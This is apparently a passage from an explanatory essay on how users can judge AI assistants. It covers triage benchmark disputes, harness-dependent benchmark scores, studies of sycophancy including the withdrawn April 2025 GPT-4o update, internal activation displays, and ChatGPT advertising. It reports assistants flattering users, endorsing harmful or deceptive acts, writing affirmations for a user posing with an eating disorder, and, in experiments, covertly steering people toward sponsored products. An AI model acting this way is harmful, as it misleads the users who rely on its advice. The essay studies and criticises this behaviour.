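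ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, came out in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each varied in 16 ways, for 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it also recommended unnecessarily urgent care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

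According to Pulse, a publication for British family doctors, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompts did resemble an exam, with instructions to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and not ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much this mattered. The 52% was based on only four cases, each in 16 variants. Two were cases of severe asthma and two were of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers gave all 60 original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

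| Question | Answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Four emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84% | 21% |

Answer format hardly changed overall accuracy but had a large effect on the four emergencies. When models answered the rewritten questions in free text, every answer scored as not urgent enough still included advice to get care soon. For the diabetes case without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or the patient couldn't take one. This advice counted as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

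The retest shows that the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often an assistant misses emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models from several companies, not the product. It also doesn't reproduce real use, because nobody answered the models' questions. A model could also give different advice on the same message in the two formats, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

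A test's set-up can matter just as much outside medicine. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, attributes the difference to the software that connected the model to the games. With the standard software, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other set-up uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

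The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap. At the highest level, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. With OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports then compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the standard software. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this too. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

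Both of Astra's scores are correct. The score from the standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models, while the other shows what Astra can do with its developer's own tools. Neither score is enough to decide whether someone with chest pain should rely on Astra.

A benchmark score measures the share of certain tasks that a particular model, run in a particular way, got right. A user needs to know whether she will make better decisions with the product than without it. To judge that from the score, she has to assume that the product works much like the tested model and that her problem resembles the test tasks. She also has to assume that she will give it the right information, recognise good advice, and would have done worse by other means. Those assumptions about the user failed in the Oxford experiment, even though the models could produce most of the correct answers.

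### Whether explaining the limits helps

If scores can mislead, developers might explain to users what a system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this in a preregistered experiment (they published their hypotheses and methods in advance). They showed 418 British adults the predictions of an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles and other marks. The AI was an image classifier, not a chatbot. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction.

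The researchers told everyone roughly how accurate the system was overall, then introduced it in one of five ways. One group saw no example predictions. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a skin mark could greatly change the prediction.

Participants then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. They could earn a bonus for estimating accuracy well. The researchers measured calibration by comparing these ratings with several measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of its predictions that were right.

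Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Compared with giving no examples, the warning about altered photographs made a reliable difference to calibration in only three of six analyses of trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable effect once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as how readily they trusted AI to begin with.

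Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of predictions, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But the researchers' measure would produce some of this difference even if participants ignored the predictions. Someone who always answers "70%" will look well calibrated if the AI was right on 70% of her set and badly calibrated if it was right on 50%. The set and the introduction mattered about equally for the trust ratings themselves, accounting for about 6% and 5% of the variation.

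Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but they were never told which predictions were right. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that an assistant's record has little effect on people who get no feedback. Participants also didn't have to make a medical decision, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have changed what they did. In real use, a warning about blurred photographs might prompt someone to take a sharper one, which a general statement that the AI can make mistakes would not.

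### What a health user needs from a test

The tasks in a test should resemble those the user will bring to the assistant. A health test should present symptoms in patients' own words, with the omissions and irrelevant details of real messages, and let the assistant ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers in advance so that testers can give different models the same conversation. Such a test would assess the assistant more fairly, but it still wouldn't show what people do with its advice.

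To justify trust in an assistant's medical advice, a test needs real users and a comparison group using the best ordinary alternative, such as a national health website. It should measure what people decide as well as what the assistant tells them. Bean's study did this with imagined symptoms, which put no one at risk. Studies of people who are actually ill can come later and need clinicians on hand, as the AMIE study had.

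Results should report each type of error separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are dangerous. Suppose two assistants each advise 1,000 people, including 50 with an emergency, and each gives the wrong advice to 100 people. The first sends 100 people with minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily. The second sends 80 such people to a doctor and tells 20 of the 50 with an emergency to wait. Both are right 90% of the time, but the second misses 40% of emergencies. The test also needs enough different emergencies to support a figure for how many are missed, and the ChatGPT Health study had only four.

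The results also have to apply to the version in use, and OpenAI told Pulse that it continually updates ChatGPT Health. Published results should include the version and settings tested, and the developer should repeat at least the most important parts of the test after a major update.

Reports of harm after an assistant's release can't yet provide the evidence that test scores lack. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a man who asked ChatGPT how to cut down on chloride, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide on its advice, and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning. His doctors couldn't see the conversation. According to the paper the article reports on, such mistakes often leave no trace that doctors or regulators can find.

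Ordinary users could understand a short summary of a good test that showed how many people with similar symptoms chose the right care with this version of the assistant, how many did so without it, and how many emergencies it missed. Until developers publish such figures, users can at least ask the assistant to interview them before it suggests a cause, and tell it where the problem is, how bad it is and how suddenly it began. These studies did not test that advice on users of ordinary chatbots, and it is no reason to delay calling an ambulance.

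## Agreeable answers and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Most users never look at test scores. They judge an assistant partly by how its answers feel. An assistant that takes their side and praises their plans seems aligned, meaning that it has their interests at heart. But a sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, may give the same impression. In April 2025, users' approval also misled OpenAI about a GPT-4o update, which it then withdrew.

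### What happened in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote.

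By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving the new one to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company launched the update because users approved, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

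A sycophantic model would have scored at least as well on approval as a sound one, so the approval figures could not show whether the update was sycophantic. The testers' unease was vaguer but more informative, because a sound model would have been less likely to cause it.

This account comes only from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and published no figures from the user trial, so outsiders can't check which change caused the problem. A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing story, but users' complaints had already made the fault public by then.

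### How training on approval rewards agreement

After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate each one, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals can cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

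Approval and accuracy usually favour the same answer. They conflict when the user is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mistaken user approves of 80% of the answers that agree with her and 50% of those that correct her. If the reward gives weight w to accuracy and 1 − w to approval, the correction earns w + 0.5(1 − w) on average and the agreeable answer earns 0.8(1 − w). The correction earns more only if

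w > 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 23%

If a new approval signal lowers the weight on accuracy from 30% to 20%, training switches from rewarding corrections to rewarding agreement, though nobody intended it. OpenAI similarly explains that several changes each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a user trial, a model that stops correcting users' mistakes can look like an improvement. Suppose users are wrong in one conversation in five, and approve of 50% of answers that correct them and 80% of all other answers. If the model stops correcting them, its approval rate rises from 74% to 80%.

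Researchers knew of the problem before 2025. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that it probably came from how developers train such models.

OpenAI said in its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users come to regret bad advice, but less when they never find out that it was bad. Someone whose assistant has taken her side in every quarrel for a year may be satisfied with it. OpenAI later addressed the problem more directly by promising to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

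### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, for social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. Earlier tests mostly counted how often a model agreed with false statements. A model can be socially sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you".

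On average, the AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points. On 3,027 advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference was 48, which would put the models at about 87% on average.

The models also endorsed the user's actions in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, even though the community had voted that every poster was in the wrong. They endorsed the act in 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest behavior, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

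The rates for advice questions and harmful acts exclude answers that took no clear position, and the typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts where the poster had been judged to be in the wrong. A new panel might have excused some of those posters, but Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead.

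Flattery was also hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models' answers seldom stated outright that users were right, and usually expressed approval in neutral, academic language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's answer described this as "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

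### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum, read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done, and wrote a message to the other person. One of the two also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of live chat.

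The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
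| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

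An exploratory analysis suggests this happened partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so readers had less cause to consider it. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, and many described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but flattery changed their judgement just as much as when they believed a person had written the reply.

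The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore arise partly because criticism made people more willing to apologise. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The researchers also measured participants' intentions right after one conversation, not what they later did.

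*Science* published an exchange about the paper in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts the central finding and calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on users' preferences. But Meng questions the comparison with humans, because people flatter each other too and strangers' comments may not resemble what a friend would say. Meng also warns that making assistants less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the letter at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

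Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply to Meng that no single comparison is right for an assistant that acts as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as the comparison because users often expect an assistant to be impartial. They leave open whether friends would flatter more or less than strangers. The choice of comparison affects the estimate of how much more sycophantic AI is than people, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply.

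### When pleasure counts against an assistant

If people trust a flattering assistant more than a candid one, their trust does not show that the assistant serves their interests. Agreement can even be evidence against candor, and the odds rule gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. Suppose a user is right in 80% of her disputes. A candid assistant that always judged correctly would agree with her 80% of the time. Suppose a sycophantic one would agree 95% of the time, whoever is right. If she starts out thinking the two are equally likely, one agreement lowers her confidence that the assistant is candid from 50% to 46%, and five in a row lower it to about 30%. A single disagreement raises it from 50% to 80%.

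These numbers are invented, and they leave out a third kind of assistant, one that contradicts everyone. Disagreement is evidence of candour only if the assistant doesn't disagree indiscriminately. A user's satisfaction can still be good evidence of competence when it comes from a result the user can see, such as a program that runs.

Agreement can affect how competent an assistant seems. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a contested topic, such as higher taxes for the rich or experiments on animals. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against. Participants rated it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Opinion agreement had a modest effect on trust, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation.

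Researchers assigned the side this model argued, so its agreement with a participant was no evidence of its competence. In other cases, it can be reasonable to trust a source less when it contradicts something one has good grounds to believe. Participants also misjudged the model's influence, finding it more persuasive when it agreed with them even though it changed their opinions more when it disagreed.

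Having a similar personality did not have the same effect. Introverts and extroverts trusted an extroverted version of the model equally, but introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did.

A human-like manner may encourage users to think an assistant cares about them. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants who found the assistant more human-like were more likely to think it had their interests in mind. They were not reliably more likely to think it honest or able, once the researchers accounted for how intelligent it seemed. But the researchers did not vary how human-like the assistant was, so some participants may have found it more human-like because they already felt it was on their side.

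Cheng and colleagues varied the assistant's tone and found that a warm, informal one had no reliable overall effect on trust or on how people judged their conflict. In the Penn State experiment, by contrast, a conversational style made false health claims more credible. The effect of tone probably depends on what the assistant is saying. Tone may also affect the model's answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* links warmth to more errors and more agreement with users' mistakes.

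### Asking from the other side

A user can check for sycophancy by describing a dispute from the other person's side. Suppose she has quarrelled with her sister about the cost of caring for their mother, and the assistant says she is right. She can open a new conversation, write as the sister and give the same facts. If the assistant now says the sister is right, its answer depended on who was asking, and she should disregard both answers.

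If the assistant gives the same verdict whichever side she tells, that is weaker evidence in its favour. The assistant could be consistently wrong, or the user may have told her sister's story in a way that still favours her own side. Including facts her sister would raise makes the check fairer. Turning off any memory of past conversations also helps, because the assistant might otherwise recognise her. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

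None of these experiments tested whether the check improves people's judgement. But the check addresses a weakness that Cheng and colleagues found, because it puts the other person's perspective into the question, which the answer might otherwise leave out. For factual questions, a user can ask before saying what she thinks.

### Published sycophancy tests

Researchers can run the same kind of comparison on thousands of questions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses a method like the hint test for stated reasons, except that the hint is always a mistaken belief held by the user. The rise in the model's error rate when the hint is added measures how much the user's belief changed its answers, because questions it gets wrong either way add equally to both rates.

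*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, published in 2026, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek on diagnostic cases with misleading context. Sycophancy rates ranged from 12.5% for Grok with a misleading cue to 54.0% for Gemini with a cue that claimed authority. Cues that claimed authority had almost three times the odds of producing sycophancy. Grok and DeepSeek had roughly half ChatGPT's odds of sycophancy, while Claude and Gemini did not differ reliably from ChatGPT.

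The wording of the cue can therefore change a model's score substantially, and a ranking on one task may not hold on another. A model that resists a wrong diagnosis might still tell a user that her quarrel was all her sister's fault. Comparing models on advice would require a test of social sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues submitted theirs in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the leading models of a year later. Sycophancy was still common in tests published in 2026, but the available evidence doesn't support a general ranking of current assistants.

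A test would help users more if it reported results for factual and personal questions separately. An independent tester should keep some questions secret so that a developer can't just train a model to handle the test's particular wording.

### Showing users what happens inside the model

The tests above measure a model's answers. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) showed users signals from inside a model during a conversation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings outsiders can examine.

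A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. For each of six traits, including sycophancy and empathy, the researchers instructed the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and averaged the activations in each case. The difference between the averages gave a direction, v, for that trait. When a user sends a message, the model's activations just before it replies, a, receive the score

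s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

A high score means the activations point strongly in the trait's direction. The display showed all six scores as a coloured wheel. A second panel showed how a selected trait changed over the conversation.

The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant no display, a fixed wheel calculated from the chatbot's instructions, or the full display, which updated after every message. Participants then rated the chatbot on the six traits, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the model's average internal scores.

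People who saw either display gave ratings that were closer to the scores than those of people who saw none, by 0.36 standard deviations. Ratings were 0.32 standard deviations closer with the updating display than with the fixed one. People who never saw a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, but their ratings became no more accurate.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers judged participants against the same internal scores that the display was based on. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine readings from a whole conversation rather than copy one. Even so, the result shows only that people can use the display to estimate its scores, not that they can recognise bad advice. One participant ignored the display and found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative throughout.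 The researchers counted this as the participant's error, but the score could have been wrong.

The researchers checked the scores against models instructed to show each trait to different degrees, and the scores closely matched those degrees. The check for changes during a conversation was less reassuring for sycophancy. With the ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the model hardly became more sycophantic or the display hardly showed the change. The researchers also did not preregister their hypotheses.

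A display like this could eventually warn users that an assistant has begun to flatter them, even when they can't tell from its tone. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't build one because they have no access to those models' activations, so the developer would have to supply it. A developer that profits when users return would have a reason to set the warning threshold too high. Outsiders would therefore need to test the display on conversations in which they already know the assistant gave in to the user.

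## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI has sold advertising space beneath ChatGPT's answers since 9 February 2026, so businesses pay it to reach people who are deciding what to buy. This may give OpenAI a reason to favour those businesses over users. That matters for alignment trust in the developer, the kind of trust users have the least evidence to judge.

### Who sees the ads and how OpenAI chooses them

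OpenAI first tested ads on logged-in American adults using ChatGPT's Free plan or its $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), every ad carries a "sponsored" label and is visually separate from the answer. Someone researching recipes, for example, might see an ad for a meal kit.

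OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how a language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries for products that might suit the user. The system then retrieves ads, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among the best candidates. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a brand's new shoes, the orchestrator may search for hiking shoes. It also uses past chats if the user has personalisation turned on, though OpenAI isn't offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland at first.

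ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ads in more than 40 countries by the end of August and revenue equivalent to $1 billion a year. By 21 October, the ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 businesses had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. However, Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites an estimate that ads reach only 43.4% of eligible users in the United States.

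### OpenAI's promises and its reasons for advertising

About three weeks before the test, OpenAI set out its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. It also said it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

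OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers, but its own ad system reads them. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. When a user clicks an ad, the link can also show the advertiser that the visitor came from ChatGPT. Users have to trust OpenAI to keep its promise, whereas Apple has tried to offer technical proof of privacy for its own AI service.

OpenAI's main reason for advertising is that ChatGPT is expensive to run and most people won't pay for it. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, an OpenAI executive says that bringing AI to everyone requires an advertising business. The argument is reasonable, since a free assistant can help people who can't afford a subscription, but it doesn't show that advertising money won't affect ChatGPT's answers.

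Anthropic, by contrast, promises that Claude's users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude will not include product placements nobody asked for (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). It advertised this policy during the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that Microsoft has supported ads in its chatbot since 2023 and that Google began testing them in AI Mode in 2025, while Perplexity's ad business seems to have stalled. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its other apps.

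Having no advertisers removes one of a company's conflicts of interest but leaves others. A developer funded by subscriptions profits when users stay, and flattery can keep them. Being ad-free can also be good marketing, as Claude's daily downloads more than tripled between January and mid-February. Forrester doubts that either company's policy will last, since OpenAI's chief executive once called advertising a last resort and Anthropic could also start selling ads.

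### What users can and cannot see

A user can see the ad, its label and a panel explaining why it appeared, but can't see whether OpenAI trained the model to prefer advertisers, gave it hidden instructions to mention them, or ranked their pages higher among the sources it reads.

OpenAI says that the orchestrator works separately from the system that writes answers, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. If so, ads are chosen to fit the conversation without influencing it. This is a sensible design, but it covers only how ChatGPT answers a question, not how OpenAI decides which model to release. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two new versions of the model that score equally well in tests, and one brings in more ad revenue because it more often turns the conversation towards things to buy. If OpenAI picks that version for the revenue, advertising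 will have changed ChatGPT's answers even though no advertiser influenced them directly. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew went wrong in a similar way, when users' approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

Shopping results are another source of doubt. When someone asks ChatGPT what to buy, it displays products that OpenAI says are not ads. Until November 2026, OpenAI's help page also said that the company's partnerships did not influence these results. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* reports that OpenAI has removed that statement. The removal doesn't show that partners now get better treatment, but users no longer have OpenAI's assurance that they don't.

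A dishonest company could make the same promises, and any penalty for breaking them may come years later. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that Facebook settled with American regulators over its privacy promises in 2011, and that a quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people. In 2019, eight years after the settlement, regulators sought a $5 billion penalty.

### Whether people notice hidden sponsorship

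*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether users notice when an assistant pushes products. The study included 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each participant chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

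| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

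Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Talking to a chatbot had little effect in itself on how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them had a large effect. When the chatbot also hid its intent, it was less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would by chance.

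The persuasion was hard to spot partly because much of it concerned the books without a sponsor. The chatbot added doubts and caveats when describing these books, or described them in a few flat words. Such descriptions predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did, although the researchers didn't vary them separately. Users watching for a sales pitch may not recognise a lukewarm description of a rival product as part of one.

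Participants who had been persuaded were no less likely than the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of them changed their minds and took the money. They may have liked their books, and choosing the wrong novel does little harm. The result might not hold for choosing a mortgage or a medicine.

Noticing no bias is very weak evidence that an assistant is neutral. The paper's figures imply that about 90% of people noticed no bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally, compared with about 78% when it was persuading them and about 85% when it was also hiding the persuasion. A user who thinks neutrality and open persuasion are equally likely, and then notices no bias, should be only about 54% confident that the assistant is neutral. If the alternative is hidden persuasion, the figure is 51%.

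OpenAI said in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. It didn't publish the measures. Even if it had, steady trust would be poor evidence that users aren't being steered, because people who don't notice steering have no reason to trust the assistant less.

An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put ads inside a chatbot's answers. Between 67% and 88% of participants, depending on the version, noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. When the chatbot displayed an icon marking sponsored content, about half said they hadn't noticed it.

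These experiments suggest what could happen if a developer broke a promise like OpenAI's, and that few users would notice. None of them tested ChatGPT's ads, which appear below the answer.

Users may have some defence against simple forms of steering towards sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an experiment in which most of 23 models, when gently instructed to favour a sponsor, recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. In the twelve models it tested, the steering was defeated when the user briefly asked for a table. A table puts the prices side by side, which makes it harder for the model to present the more expensive flight as the better choice. Asking for one may not help if the model's training favours the sponsor or the table leaves out the best option.

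### What marketing firms have measured

The largest published measurements of ChatGPT's ads come from firms that sell marketing services. These firms have a commercial reason to publish striking findings, and academic reviewers haven't checked their measurements.

SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in search and AI answers, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in ChatGPT on 23 July 2026. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that 12,974 of the prompts produced an ad, always below the answer. The answer did not cite the advertiser's website in 96.37% of those cases, and it mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of them.

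These figures are evidence against the simplest kind of influence, in which every brand that buys an ad also gets cited. They don't settle whether advertising affects answers, because they don't show how often the same brands would have appeared if they hadn't advertised. A rate of 4.44% is more than double what they would have had if ChatGPT otherwise mentioned them 2% of the time, but a drop if it otherwise mentioned them 8% of the time. Brands that ChatGPT rarely mentions also have the most reason to buy ads, so a low overlap would be likely even if advertising made mentions more likely. An answer can also help an advertiser without naming it, by describing its competitors less favorably.

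OpenAI also said that during the test ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive topics such as health, yet in the same data Deda found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. This doesn't necessarily break the promise, because the prompts were all commercial and OpenAI distinguishes between kinds of health conversation. An engineer told AdExchanger that ads are off limits when someone discusses their own mental health problems but may be acceptable when someone is learning about mental illness in general. A user who had read only the promise would probably not expect that distinction.

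Another firm, Seer Interactive, claims that OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT for advertising by making unpaid brand mentions scarce. Its *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* analysed 206,412 answers and 43 brands. From about 1 December 2025, citations per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4. The share of answers mentioning the brands rose from 41.3% in late November to 46.2% in December, then fell to about 37% by late January.

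The figures may be right, but the timing doesn't show the cause. Developers change their models and search tools for many reasons, and PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports one that fits these dates. On 2 December OpenAI declared a "code red", telling staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's basic quality and postponing work on advertising. Better search could produce more citations, and people also shop differently in December and January.

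Seer's explanation is also too flexible, since it treats the rise in mentions as testing and the fall as deliberate scarcity. Of the 43 brands, 24 (about 56%) lost visibility. No brand had yet bought an ad, so the data can't show whether ChatGPT favored advertisers.

### An audit that could find influence

An outside auditor could do better by sending the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads, before and after a group of brands starts advertising. The auditor would count how often ChatGPT recommends those brands and how often it recommends similar brands that don't advertise. Suppose the auditor got the following results, which are invented for illustration.

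| Brands and accounts | Recommended before | Recommended after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, accounts with ads | 20% | 29% | +9 |
| Other brands, accounts with ads | 20% | 23% | +3 |
| Advertisers, accounts without ads | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| Other brands, accounts without ads | 20% | 23% | +3 |

Brands that didn't advertise gained 3 points on both kinds of account, perhaps because an update made ChatGPT name more brands in each answer. Advertisers gained a further 2 points even on accounts without ads. The extra gain could have an innocent explanation, such as a new product launched with the campaign. A retailer may also have given OpenAI its product catalogue, which, according to Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*, supplies both ads and ordinary shopping answers.

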